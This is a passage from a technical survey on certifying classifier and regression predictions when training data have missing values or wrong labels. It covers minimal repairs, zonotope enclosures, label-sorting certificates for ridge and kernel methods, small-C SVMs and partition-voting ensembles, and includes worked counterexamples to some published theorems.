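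Zhen and colleagues tested the published algorithms on the datasets from their certain-model experiments. They report approximately certain models for Gisette with values missing from 5 and 10 percent of the examples, and for TUANDROMD with values missing from 5 percent. None of these three cases had a certain model. At 10 percent, they found no approximately certain model for TUANDROMD or Malware. Among the datasets with naturally missing values, they report approximately certain models for Intel-Sensor and Communities, but not for Air-Quality, Water-Potability, Online Education or Breast Cancer.

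On Intel-Sensor, the approximately certain SVM was 98.43 percent accurate, compared with 98.39 percent after dropping the incomplete examples and 97.50 percent with mean imputation. Finding it took about 40 minutes, while each of the simpler methods took under five. On Communities, the regression model had a test mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 1.30 for mean imputation. This dataset has more features than training examples, so the gap may come from ordinary least squares overfitting. These test results do not establish that the models are within the threshold for every repair, because the algorithms rely on edge repairs.

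### Minimal repair

In their 2025 paper on partial cleaning, revised in March 2026, Zhen and colleagues define a minimal repair as the smallest set of examples whose missing values must be filled in to guarantee that a certain model exists. Finding one exactly is NP-hard, so they approximate it.

Their method for the SVM relies on a theorem that an incomplete example belongs to the minimal repair if and only if it is a support vector in some edge repair. The algorithm tests each incomplete example as follows:

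1. Start from an edge repair, which is random for the first example tested.
2. Go through every missing value in the dataset. For each, train one SVM with the value at its lowest end and one with it at its highest, and keep the end that gives the tested example the smaller margin.
3. Train a final SVM, and select the example if its margin is at most 1.

With 100 incomplete examples that each lack one value, a full pass requires 20,100 training runs. Successive datasets differ in only one entry, so the algorithm can update the previous SVM, which is typically about ten times as fast as training from scratch. It then repeats the procedure on the remaining incomplete examples until it selects no more of them.

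The theorem is wrong in both directions. In the earlier example with (0.5, t) and (0, 1), the incomplete example is a support vector in every repair, but (0.5, 1) is already a certain model, so the minimal repair is empty. The algorithm would still select the incomplete example, although the paper claims it never selects an unnecessary one.

Checking only the edge repairs can also miss examples that need filling in. Let C = 1 and take three positive examples, (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, t) and (0.9, 3, s), with t between −1 and 1 and s between −0.1 and 0.1. At t = 0, the first two examples alone give the weights (1, 0, 0). The third then has a margin of 0.9, so it is a support vector and the model depends on s. At t = 1 or t = −1, the first two examples alone give the weights (5/6, 1/6, t/3). The third then has a margin of at least 1.21, so it is not a support vector in any edge repair. But if t turns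 out to be 0, there is no certain model until someone also fills in s.

This cannot happen with a single incomplete example, because the model trained on the other examples is then fixed, and the incomplete example's margin under that model is lowest at an edge repair. With two incomplete examples, the missing value in one can change the model that determines whether the missing value in the other matters.

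### Almost minimal repair

An almost minimal repair is the smallest set of incomplete examples that, once filled in, guarantees an approximately certain model. To search for one, Zhen and colleagues give each incomplete example a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means filling it in. The algorithm repeatedly looks for an edge repair with a large excess loss and adjusts the model to reduce its loss on that repair. It also adjusts the scores, balancing the number of examples to fill in against a penalty for exceeding the threshold. The penalty grows while the excess loss is above the threshold, which pushes more scores towards 1. Finally, the algorithm ranks the examples by score and takes as many from the top as it needs to meet the threshold.

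The paper argues that the resulting set is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor on the order of ln n, where n is the number of training examples. It compares the procedure to a greedy set-cover algorithm and assumes that filling in further examples has diminishing returns. The method also assumes that the worst repair is always an edge repair, so meeting the threshold in the algorithm's search does not guarantee an approximately certain model.

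Zhen and colleagues tested both methods by deleting values at random from complete datasets, then restoring the true values in the examples each method selected. Each cell in the table gives the share of incomplete examples repaired, followed by the test accuracy, both in percent.

| Dataset | Examples with gaps | Accuracy on true data | Minimal repair | Almost minimal repair | ActiveClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
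| Malware | 20% | 95.61 | 18.7 / 96.7 | 1.9 / 95.6 | 6.4 / 93.1 |
| Malware | 40% | 95.03 | 21.1 / 92.4 | 2.1 / 92.6 | 3.4 / 92.2 |
| Malware | 60% | 95.91 | 16.7 / 96.4 | 3.0 / 95.2 | 3.3 / 88.7 |
| TUANDROMD | 20% | 98.67 | 11.9 / 98.7 | 1.9 / 97.8 | 3.8 / 97.5 |
| TUANDROMD | 40% | 98.77 | 11.1 / 98.8 | 0.9 / 97.7 | 3.5 / 97.4 |
| TUANDROMD | 60% | 98.77 | 11.8 / 98.8 | 1.7 / 97.9 | 2.5 / 97.5 |

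An exact minimal repair would give the same SVM as the true data, and therefore the same accuracy. The TUANDROMD results fit this closely. On Malware, accuracy is higher than on the true data in two cases and about 2.6 points lower in the third. Some of these differences are training noise, since even the accuracy on the true data varies between rows.

On Credit Default, a dataset of 30,000 examples, the minimal-repair method selected 30 percent of the incomplete examples when values were missing completely at random, however many were missing. When the gaps depended on the data, it selected about 45 percent at every level. These constant percentages strengthen the suspicion that the experiments capped the size of the selected set. Accuracy was about 81 percent with every method, so we can learn little from this dataset about which examples matter.

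On datasets with naturally missing values, the almost minimal repair was often tiny, with 6.7 percent of the incomplete examples in Breast Cancer and at most 0.3 percent in Water-Potability (about one example), Online Education and Bankruptcy. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of full imputation. This may mean that the algorithm found the few examples that matter, or that imputation hardly affects accuracy on these datasets. A comparison with random sets of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments compare only the two repair methods, ActiveClean and full imputation.

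The time saved depends on how long imputation takes. On the Bankruptcy dataset, filling in every incomplete example with a diffusion model took 7,620 seconds, compared with about 2,290 for the minimal repair and 20 for the almost minimal one, including the time to select the examples. With nearest-neighbour imputation, filling in every incomplete example took 4.8 seconds and the minimal repair took 29.

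For linear regression, the method selects incomplete features instead of examples. It starts with a model trained on the complete features and repeatedly adds the incomplete feature with the largest cosine similarity to the residual, until all remaining similarities are below a threshold. This relaxes the orthogonality condition in the exact test for a certain model. But a small similarity does not imply a small excess loss. In the regression example at t = 4.5, the similarity between the second feature and the residual is only 0.09, yet adding the feature reduces the loss from 2 to 0. The similarity is low because the feature is almost parallel to the complete one, but its component orthogonal to the complete feature, (0.5, −0.5, 0), is parallel to the residual.

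### Enclosing every possible model

Zhu and colleagues compute a set that contains the optimal model for every possible dataset, so they don't need to search for the worst repair. Their system, ZORRO, applies to ridge regression and allows uncertainty in both features and labels. It represents each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of error symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. For example, a missing value known to lie between 1 and 2 becomes 1.5 + 0.5ε. A vector whose entries have this form ranges over a zonotope, a convex shape that is symmetric about its centre.

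Because different quantities can share a symbol, a zonotope records which of them vary together. If t = 1.5 + 0.5ε, then t − t is exactly 0. Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest values of t, so it would put t − t between −1 and 1.

Applying the closed-form solution for ridge regression to these expressions would produce ratios of polynomials, and Zhu and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute prediction ranges from those. They instead run gradient descent on the expressions, so each step updates the models for all possible datasets at once. Because each step multiplies symbols together, the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of steps. To keep the expressions manageable, the method replaces products of symbols with linear expressions that cover all their values, and it merges symbols when there are too many. Both operations can enlarge the set of models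 but never remove one from it.

The process ends when a further step leaves the set unchanged. Zhu and colleagues prove that this fixed point contains the optimal weights for every possible dataset. However, approximation errors can compound from step to step, and in one of their examples the zonotope keeps growing even though a suitable enclosure exists. They solve this for ridge regression by splitting the weights into a constant part, a part that shares symbols with the data and a part with only new symbols. With a suitable way of merging symbols, they obtain a formula for the fixed point.

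A small example shows how such an enclosure works. Suppose there is one training example, with feature t between 1 and 2 and label 1, and ridge regression minimises (tw − 1)² + w². The optimal weight is t/(t² + 1), which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as t increases. Half the gradient is (t² + 1)w − t. We substitute t = 1.5 + 0.5ε and look for a weight of the form

w = c + aε + rν,

where ν is a new error symbol. The product contains ε², which lies between 0 and 1, so we replace it with ½ + ½ε′. We also replace ε³ with a new symbol. Choosing c = 16/35 and a = −2/35 cancels the constant term and the term in ε, which leaves an error of at most 1/35. Since t² + 1 is at least 2, setting r = 1/70 is enough to absorb this error, and small gradient steps then never leave the enclosure. The resulting range for w is from 27/70 to 37/70, or about 0.386 to 0.529. It contains the true range from 0.4 to 0.5 but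 is 43 percent wider.

Given a zonotope of weights, the range of scores for an input x is easy to compute because the score is linear in the weights. We combine the multiples of each symbol into one coefficient. The range then extends from the score at the zonotope's centre by the sum of the coefficients' absolute values in each direction. As before, the prediction is certain if this range does not include zero. For any single input, the looseness in the range comes from the approximations that make the set a zonotope, not from its convexity, since a linear score has the same extremes over a set of models as over its convex hull.

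The ridge penalty helps control this looseness. In the example, we divided the leftover error by the smallest possible value of t² + 1, where the 1 comes from the penalty. With several features, the divisor is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX + λI over all repairs. In the earlier regression example, the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is about 0.023 at t = 4.5, so without a penalty, this kind of enclosure may have to allow for errors in the weights about 43 times as large as the leftover error in the gradient. A penalty with λ = 1 reduces that factor to about 1, but it also changes the models and therefore the predictions we are trying to certify.

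## Uncertain labels: when the score is a weighted sum of the labels

In ridge regression, uncertain labels are much easier to handle than uncertain features. The solution w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy has the inputs inside a matrix inverse, which is why the score can rise and fall as a missing feature value moves through its range. The labels y appear only once, outside the inverse. If the inputs are fixed, the score of a test input x is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels:

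f(x) = Σ_i z_i y_i, where z = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x.

The weights z_i depend on x, λ and the training inputs, but not on the labels. We can compute them once and then work out the effect of any label change without retraining.

### Finding the worst label changes by sorting

Let ŷ be the original class, and let g_i be the largest amount by which an allowed change to label i can lower ŷ·f(x). The effects of several changes simply add up, so if at most r labels are wrong, the worst case is

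min over D′ in U of ŷ · f(x; D′) = ŷ · f(x) − (the sum of the r largest g_i).

We find it by sorting the g_i. With at most five wrong labels out of 100, we sort 100 numbers instead of doing about 79 million training runs.

With labels of −1 and +1, example i contributes a_i = ŷ z_i y_i to the total. Flipping its label turns a_i into −a_i, which lowers the total by 2a_i. Suppose five training examples contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, which sum to 1.1. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 1.1 − 2(0.5) = 0.1, so the predicted class stays the same. No other single flip lowers the total as much, so no single flip can change the class. Flipping the second label as well as the first gives 0.1 − 2(0.4) = −0.7, which does change it. The certified radius is therefore exactly 1.

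The same argument works for continuous labels. The score is linear in each label, so its extremes are at the ends of the label's range. If any number of labels may be wrong, we don't need to sort, because we can set every label to its worst endpoint at once.

The certificate assumes that λ stays the same when the labels change. If we chose λ by testing several values against the uncertain labels, different labels could lead to a different λ, and the score would no longer be linear in the labels. Choosing λ on separate data avoids this if we trust the labels in that data.

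### Kernel ridge regression

Ridge regression has an equivalent form that uses the inputs only through inner products. Since Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) = (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ, we can move the inverse to the other side of Xᵀ and write the score as

f(x) = (Xx)ᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products between training inputs, and those of Xx are the inner products between the training inputs and x. Replacing them with kernel values gives kernel ridge regression:

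f(x) = k_tᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The score is still a weighted sum of the labels, now with weights (K + λI)⁻¹k_t, where K is the kernel matrix and k_t holds the kernel values between the test input and the training inputs. The same sort therefore gives an exact certificate. A curved decision boundary does not by itself prevent this, because the kernel can make the score nonlinear in the inputs but leaves it linear in the labels.

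For example, suppose the training inputs are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with labels +1, −1 and +1. No linear classifier can fit these labels. We use an RBF kernel with γ = ln 2, which makes the kernel value ½ at distance 1 and 1/16 at distance 2, and set λ = 1. The weights and scores are as follows.

| Test input | Weights on the three labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.466, 0.138, −0.018 | 0.310 |
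| 1 | 0.138, 0.431, 0.138 | −0.155 |
| 2 | −0.018, 0.138, 0.466 | 0.310 |

The model classifies all three inputs correctly, but flipping the label of the nearest training example changes each prediction. With five copies of each training example and λ = 5, the scores are the same, but each copy has a fifth of the original weight. At 0, one flip lowers the score to 0.124 and a second lowers it to −0.062, so the certified radius is 1. At 1, a single flip still changes the class.

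The kernel matrix is the main computational burden. For n training examples it has n² entries (2.5 billion when n is 50,000), and factorising K + λI takes on the order of n³ operations. Each test input then requires about n² operations for its weights and n log n for the sort.

### How many predictions survive wrong labels?

*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) developed the sorting method for linear models. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer et al., 2023) extended the work and placed it in a broader account of unreliable data. Both papers mainly address social bias and human error, but the certificate also covers an adversary. In one example, a company predicts salaries for new employees from what it pays current ones, and suspects that it underpays women by up to $10,000. Each woman's label can then be anything from her recorded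 salary to $10,000 more, while the men's labels are fixed.

In regression, a prediction counts as robust if it stays within a chosen distance ε of the original. In an example from the 2022 paper, the weights are (−1, 2) and the labels are (3, 4), so the prediction is 5. If one label may be wrong by up to 1, changing the second label has the largest effect, and the prediction stays between 3 and 7. It is robust for ε = 3 but would not be for ε = 1.

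The classification experiments use four datasets. MNIST 1/7 contains images of handwritten ones and sevens. The Income task is to predict from census data whether a person in Wisconsin earned over $50,000. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and LAR contains mortgage applications that lenders approved or rejected. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that are certain when the given share of training labels may be wrong.

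| Dataset | 0.1% wrong | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 98.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 38.8 |
| COMPAS | 96.2 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 46.6 | 31.9 |
| LAR | 93.9 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 33.7 | 16.2 |
| Income | 91.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 12.1 |

The Income training set has 26,153 examples, so 0.1 percent is only 26 labels. Yet for 8.9 percent of the people in the test set, flipping some set of 26 labels would change the prediction. These are worst cases, and the set differs from person to person, so random errors at the same rate would change far fewer predictions. But the certificate is exact, so the low figures at 2 and 3 percent come from the models rather than from a loose bound.

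The table includes wrong predictions as well as correct ones. The LAR model is 61.9 percent accurate, and 93.9 percent of its predictions are certain when 0.1 percent of labels may be wrong. Therefore, at least 32 percent of the test applications have predictions that are certain but wrong.

These models use the value of λ that gives the highest accuracy. Meyer and colleagues found that a larger λ makes more predictions certain but lowers accuracy, because the model then fits individual labels less closely.

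In the regression version of the Income task, a prediction is robust if it stays within $2,000. If 1 percent of the salaries may be wrong by up to $4,000, 91.2 percent of predictions are robust. This falls to 69.6 percent if the errors may reach $10,000, and to 14.2 percent if they are limited to $4,000 but affect 5 percent of salaries. Doubling both the maximum salary error and the $2,000 tolerance would leave these results unchanged, because the score is linear in the labels.

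Restricting which labels may be wrong can make many more predictions certain. If up to 12 percent of labels can change, none of the Wisconsin predictions are certain. If only the negative labels of Black people can change, over 95 percent are certain. But Black people make up 2.6 percent of that dataset, so at most 2.6 percent of the labels can change in that case, far below the 12 percent allowed. If only the positive labels of White people can change, over 60 percent of predictions are certain.

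Choosing a perturbation set partly means judging what went wrong. Assuming that women are underpaid lets women's labels rise, while assuming that men are overpaid lets men's labels fall. Both assumptions describe the same pay gap, but they can lead to different certificates. In the experiments, when errors were restricted to one group, the share of predictions that were certain usually rose more for the other group. Even without such a restriction, predictions for men were more often certain than predictions for women in four of the five states studied, sometimes by over 20 percentage points.

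Meyer and colleagues list their use of the closed-form solution as a limitation, since practitioners often train by gradient descent. But sorting only requires the score to be a weighted sum of the labels. With a squared loss, each gradient step adds a term that is linear in the labels and the model's current weights. If training starts from zero and the step sizes and number of steps are fixed in advance, the final score is still a weighted sum of the labels, and sorting works with the weights from that sum. It can fail if the labels influence when training stops.

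### A faster check for many test inputs

The exact method needs a new set of weights and a new sort for each test input. To avoid this, Meyer and colleagues also compute the smallest box that contains every possible model. Each coefficient of w is a weighted sum of the labels, so the sorting method gives its exact lowest and highest values, which are the limits of the box. Interval arithmetic on the box then bounds the score for any test input.

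The bound can be loose because different coefficients may reach their extremes under different label changes. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both labels are 1, and the second label could be as low as −2. Least squares gives w₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/2 and w₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/2. The score at (1, 1) is w₁ + w₂ = y₁, which is always 1. But w₁ ranges from −0.5 to 1 and w₂ from 0 to 1.5, so the box allows scores from −0.5 to 2.5 and the check fails. The kind of zonotope that Zhu and colleagues use would represent these models exactly, because w is a linear function of the uncertain label.

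In the 2023 experiments, with λ chosen to keep accuracy within 2 percentage points of the best, the box was enough to prove about 90 percent of MNIST 1/7 predictions and over 60 percent of Income predictions certain when 1 percent of labels might be wrong. In one comparison when 2 percent might be wrong, 80 percent of predictions were certain, but the box was not enough to prove any of them certain.

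The box saves time on large test sets. For 10,000 Income predictions, it took 31 seconds and the exact method took 384. Both are much faster than a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs on the same problem. For 100 Income predictions, the solver took 499 seconds and the exact method took 2.5.

### Support vector machines whose dual weights are all equal

The score of an SVM, Σ_i α_i y_i k(x_i, x), also has the form of a weighted sum of the labels, but the dual weights α_i themselves depend on the labels. Flipping one label can move the boundary and change which examples are support vectors. For ordinary values of C, an exact certificate has to account for how the weights change when the SVM is retrained on the altered labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer linear program.

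Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the problem by making C so small that the dual weights cannot change. Their method, ScaLabelCert, relies on a simple condition on the kernel matrix. If

Σ_j |k(x_i, x_j)| ≤ 1/C for every training example i,

then α_i = C for every i, whatever the labels are.

The proof follows from the optimality conditions for the SVM without offset. The margin of example i is

y_i f(x_i) = Σ_j α_j y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j).

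Each α_j is at most C and each product y_i y_j is −1 or +1, so the margin is at most C Σ_j |k(x_i, x_j)|, which is at most 1 by the condition. If the margin is below 1, the optimality conditions require α_i = C. If it is exactly 1, every inequality we used must be an equality, so α_j = C for every j with k(x_i, x_j) ≠ 0. This includes i itself, because k(x_i, x_i) cannot be zero when the margin is 1. We never used the particular values of the labels, so α_i = C for every choice of labels.

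With an RBF kernel, no kernel value exceeds 1, so C = 1/n always satisfies the condition. The predicted class is then the sign of Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x), since the common factor C does not affect the sign. Each example contributes ŷ y_i k(x_i, x), and we find the certified radius by sorting these contributions as before. We need only the n kernel values for the test input, not the full kernel matrix, so each certificate takes on the order of n log n operations once we have those values.

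Every training example in this SVM is a support vector with the same dual weight, so training reduces to adding up the examples. The classifier is a vote in which each example counts in proportion to its kernel value with the test point, much like a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier. Kernel ridge regression has the same limit as λ grows. For very large λ, its weights (K + λI)⁻¹k_t are close to k_t/λ, so it predicts the same classes unless the vote is nearly tied.

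The theorem requires the version of the SVM without an offset. An offset adds a constraint to the dual that equal dual weights satisfy only when the classes are the same size, and flipping one label in a balanced training set makes the sizes unequal. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) shows that, for an SVM with an offset, the weight vector points along the difference between the class means when the classes are balanced and C is small enough. When the classes are unbalanced and C is below a threshold derived in the paper, the SVM assigns every training point to the larger class. In the paper's example, this happens with 21 points in one class and 20 in the other, even though the class means are four standard deviations apart.

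### What a small C costs in accuracy

Dropping the offset prevents this failure, but equal dual weights can still give a poor classifier. The example from the first section, with a negative example at 0 and the positive one at p = 2, shows this when a constant feature replaces the offset. The kernel matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 5), so the condition holds for C up to 1/6. Both dual weights then equal C, and the score at x is C(2x + 1) − C = 2Cx. The boundary is at 0, where the negative example lies, whereas the maximum-margin boundary is at 1. The classifier gets every negative point between 0 and 1 wrong because, with both weights equal to C, the influence of the larger input can't be reduced.

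Unequal class sizes can have a similar effect. If 90 percent of the training examples are positive and the kernel is so wide that all its values are close to 1, the positive examples outweigh the negative ones everywhere. An ordinary SVM can compensate by giving the smaller class larger dual weights.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues accept that a small C may not give the best accuracy, but accuracy remained competitive in their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. When they varied C and the number of training examples, accuracy was constant wherever the condition held, as the theorem implies.

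CIFAR-10 is a favourable case, partly because its classes are equal in size. The classifier also uses features from SimCLR, which learns to represent images without labels, and these features already separate the classes well. The network that takes these features as input has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so its neural tangent kernel is essentially an inner product and the classifier is linear in the features. The certificate treats the features as fixed, which is reasonable here because changing labels cannot affect them.

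They did not repeat the comparison on MNIST, where the condition allows values of C on the order of 100. If we divide every kernel value by 100 and multiply C by 100, the SVM makes the same predictions, so without knowing the scale of the kernel, we can't tell from a large threshold on C whether the condition does much harm.

### More than two classes

For several classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues train one SVM per class to separate that class from the rest, then predict the class with the highest score. When the dual weights are equal, the predicted class is the one whose examples have the largest sum of kernel values.

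To change a prediction, an adversary has to make another class's sum exceed the predicted class's sum. Suppose the model predicts dog for a test image, and the dog sum exceeds the cat sum by 0.8. Changing a training label from dog to cat reduces this gap by twice that example's kernel value, because it lowers the dog sum and raises the cat sum. Changing a label from frog to cat reduces the gap by the kernel value only once, because it leaves the dog sum unchanged. If the two largest available reductions are 0.6 and 0.5, the adversary needs two changes. Sorting the possible reductions gives the smallest number of changes needed for each rival class, and the lowest of these numbers gives an exact certificate.

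This works even if a third class ends up ahead of both cat and dog, because the prediction has still changed. Finding the fewest changes that make one particular class win, however, is NP-hard, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on that number instead.

### Voting across separate parts of the data

Another way to limit the effect of wrong labels is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. If the division doesn't depend on the labels, changing one label can affect only one model. This gives a certificate for any type of base model. For example, if ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the original class, an adversary has to switch four votes to change the prediction, so it withstands at least three label changes.

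The certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that one label change can switch any vote. It also limits the certified radius to half the number of models (500 for 1,000 models), which is why earlier work divided the data into hundreds of parts.

EnsembleCert, the other method in the paper by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, replaces this assumption with a certificate for each model. Suppose the eight models in the majority need at least 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 flips to change their votes. Changing four of those votes takes at least 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 13 flips, so the ensemble withstands 12 flips instead of three.

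With more than two classes, switching a vote from the leader to the rival closes the gap by two votes, while switching it to a third class closes the gap by one but may require fewer flips. Finding the combination of switches that needs the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, which dynamic programming solves in time proportional to the square of the number of models for each rival class. In this setting, there are only bounds on the number of flips needed to switch each model's vote, but the resulting lower and upper bounds on the ensemble's radius are nearly equal in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, certification with SVMs took about five seconds per image for 50 models and just under two minutes for 500.

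### Is one model better than many?

On CIFAR-10, a single small-C SVM trained on all 50,000 examples had non-trivial certified accuracy for up to 1,000 label flips, or 2 percent of the labels. In earlier results, majority voting certified no test image beyond 500 flips. The single SVM also had higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same type of model.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose there are two classes and the N parts are so similar that each model needs m flips to change its vote. An adversary can defeat the ensemble by switching about half of the models, which takes about Nm/2 flips. A single SVM adds up the contributions from all the parts, so the adversary has to overcome all of them, which takes about Nm flips. The ensemble therefore withstands only about half as many flips.

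The calculation also suggests that the number of parts should hardly matter for an ensemble. Doubling N halves the size of each part, so m also roughly halves, until it reaches 1. This matches the results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST 1/7, where the median certified radius stayed roughly constant until the parts became so small that a single flip could switch a vote. On full MNIST, however, the median fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

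For kernel ridge regression, the best number of parts depends on λ. At λ = 100 on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images withstand at least 219 flips with 10 parts and at least 173 with 1,000. At λ = 0.1 on MNIST, the medians are 356 for 12 parts and 82 for 1,200. But at λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median rises almost in proportion to the number of parts. A weak penalty lets a few labels dominate each model, so the assumption that one flip can switch a model's vote is nearly true, and more parts help.

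The effect of partitioning is hard to isolate in this comparison for two reasons. First, the same λ regularises a small part more strongly than a large one, which is why λ had to grow with the number of copies to keep the scores the same in the example with copied training points. Second, the medians cover only correctly classified images, so unlike certified accuracy, they do not penalise a setting that makes more mistakes.

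Changing the voting rule can also improve certified accuracy. *Run-Off Election* (2023) introduces an election procedure that improves it by up to 3 or 4 percent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Applied to a boosted form of partition voting, the procedure gains 12 to 27 percent over the previous best results. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compare EnsembleCert with plain majority voting, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain against Run-Off Election.

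## Missing feature values in kernel support vector machines

A kernel SVM is a linear SVM in the feature space, so part of the theory of certain models applies to it unchanged. Training is still a convex problem with a unique optimal w, which is now a vector in the feature space. An example whose margin stays above 1 still has no effect on the model, and if a certain model exists, every prediction is still certain.

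A missing value affects the margin differently in a kernel SVM than in a linear one. In a linear SVM, the score Σ_j α_j y_j (x_j·x) equals w·x, so a missing value t in feature m contributes w_m t, which is linear in t. With a kernel, each support vector contributes its own curve α_j y_j k(x, x_j), whose sign depends on the label. The sum of these curves can rise and fall several times as t moves through its range.

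For a fixed linear model, we could find the worst repair of an example by setting each missing value to one end of its range, but this no longer works with a nonlinear kernel. Suppose the complete examples are positives at −2 and 2 and a negative at 0, and we train with an RBF kernel, γ = 0.25 and C = 3. All three examples then have a margin of exactly 1. Suppose also that an incomplete positive example could be anywhere between −2 and 2. Its margin is 1 at both ends of the range but −1 at 0, where it coincides with the negative example.

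### The general condition

Zhen and colleagues train the SVM on the complete examples alone, as in the linear case. Let α⋄_j be the resulting dual weights. Their condition for a certain model is that every incomplete example i satisfies

min over repairs x_i′ of x_i of y_i Σ_j α⋄_j y_j k(x_i′, x_j) ≥ 1,

where the sum runs over the complete examples. Examples with zero dual weight drop out of it. If the condition holds, we can give every incomplete example a dual weight of zero in every repair. The optimality conditions are then satisfied, so the model trained on the complete examples is certain.

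The model in this condition is fixed, so the incomplete examples do not interact and we can check them one at a time. For each example, we must determine how low the kernel machine's score can go as the input moves within a box. This is the same calculation as in test-time robustness, except that the moving input is a training example and the threshold is 1 instead of 0.

Zhen and colleagues present the condition as both necessary and sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on the kernel. It is necessary with an RBF kernel if each missing value ranges over an interval. The images of distinct inputs under an RBF kernel are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. So if an incomplete example had a positive dual weight over some part of its range, moving it within that part would change w in a way the other examples could not offset.

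With a polynomial kernel, the same model can be optimal for every value of a missing feature even when the condition fails. Suppose there is a single feature, the kernel is (xz)², C = 1, and the training data are a complete positive example at 1 and an incomplete positive example at t, where t can be any number. Training on the complete example alone gives the score x². The incomplete example's margin is then t², which is 0 at t = 0, so the condition fails. But the score x² is optimal for every t. When t is between −1 and 1, the incomplete example has a dual weight of 1 and contributes t² to the weight on x², while the complete example's dual weight falls to 1 − t², so the total stays at 1. For other values of t, the incomplete example contributes nothing.

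### Polynomial kernels

For the polynomial kernel (x·z + c)^q, Zhen and colleagues replace the minimisation with two simple checks. Their Theorem 6.1 states that a certain model exists if and only if

- every support vector of the model trained on the complete examples is zero in every incomplete feature;
- every incomplete example has a margin above 1 when we compute its kernel values from its known features alone.

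These checks are sufficient. If the support vectors are zero in the incomplete features, every inner product multiplies the missing values by zero, so they cannot affect the margin. The checks take one training run and one pass over the data.

They are not necessary, though both the preprint and the published version claim that they are. Consider the kernel (x·z)² and three complete examples, two positives at (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) and a negative at (0, 0, 1). The kernel value between any two of them is 0, and their kernel values with themselves are 4, 4 and 1. With C of at least 1, the dual weights are therefore ¼, ¼ and 1. For an incomplete positive example (2, t, 0), the score is

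¼(2 + t)² + ¼(2 − t)² = 2 + t²/2.

This is at least 2 for every t, so the incomplete example is never a support vector and a certain model exists. But both positive support vectors are nonzero in the second feature, so the theorem wrongly implies that no certain model exists.

The proof by Zhen and colleagues is mistaken in concluding that any support vector that is nonzero in the incomplete feature violates the general condition. They argue that its inner product with the incomplete example goes to infinity as the missing value does, but the condition requires only that the margin never fall below 1. When the degree is even, the support vectors of the example's own class can push the margin towards plus infinity whether the missing value goes to plus or minus infinity. Contributions from different support vectors can also cancel.

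Theorem 6.1 is too strict even at degree 1, where the kernel with c = 0 is the ordinary inner product, because it does not account for cancellation between support vectors. With complete examples at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and an incomplete positive example (3, missing), the linear SVM test accepted the model (1, 0). Theorem 6.1 rejects this model because both support vectors have a 1 in the second feature, even though their contributions to that feature's weight cancel.

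If an example has only one missing value, there is an easy way to avoid the theorem. Write s_j for the part of x·x_j + c that comes from the known features. The margin is then

y_i Σ_j α⋄_j y_j (s_j + x_jm t)^q,

which is a polynomial in t of degree at most q. We can add up its coefficients in one pass over the support vectors and find its minimum over the range by checking the ends and the points where its derivative is zero. This evaluates the general condition exactly. In the example above, it would give 2 + t²/2 and accept the model. An example with several missing values leads to a polynomial in several variables, which is much harder to minimise.

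### RBF kernels

An RBF SVM without an offset never has a certain model if a missing value can be any real number. Some repair then puts the incomplete example so far from every support vector that its score is close to 0, which leaves its margin below 1. A certain model therefore requires a known range for every missing value, and the support vectors of the example's own class have to keep its margin at 1 or more throughout that range. This becomes less likely as γ grows, because each support vector then affects only a small neighbourhood.

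The margin is a sum of bumps and dips, so minimising it is not a convex problem. Zhen and colleagues instead bound each term separately. Lemma 6.2 states that, for any kernel, a certain model exists if every incomplete example satisfies

Σ_j min over x_i′ of y_i α⋄_j y_j k(x_i′, x_j) > 1.

The minimum uses the smallest possible kernel value for support vectors of the example's own class and the largest for those of the other class. A sum of separate minima never exceeds the minimum of the sum, so the test is sound.

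Theorem 6.3 gives the extreme values for the RBF kernel. The exponent contains a sum of squared differences, one per feature, so we can treat each missing value separately. The kernel value is smallest when every missing value is at whichever end of its range is farther from x_j. It is largest when every missing value equals the corresponding value in x_j, which leaves only the known features in the distance. (If x_j lies outside the range, the true maximum is smaller. The formula is still sound there, but using the nearer end of the range would tighten it.)

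The bound is loose because different terms can use different values for the same missing entry. Let γ = 0.25, and take complete positives at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a complete negative at (0, 10). The negative is so far away that its effect on the positives is negligible. With C of at least 1, each positive has a dual weight of about 0.731. For an incomplete positive example (t, 0) with t between −0.8 and 0.8, the margin is

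0.731 · (exp(−0.25(t − 1)²) + exp(−0.25(t + 1)²)).

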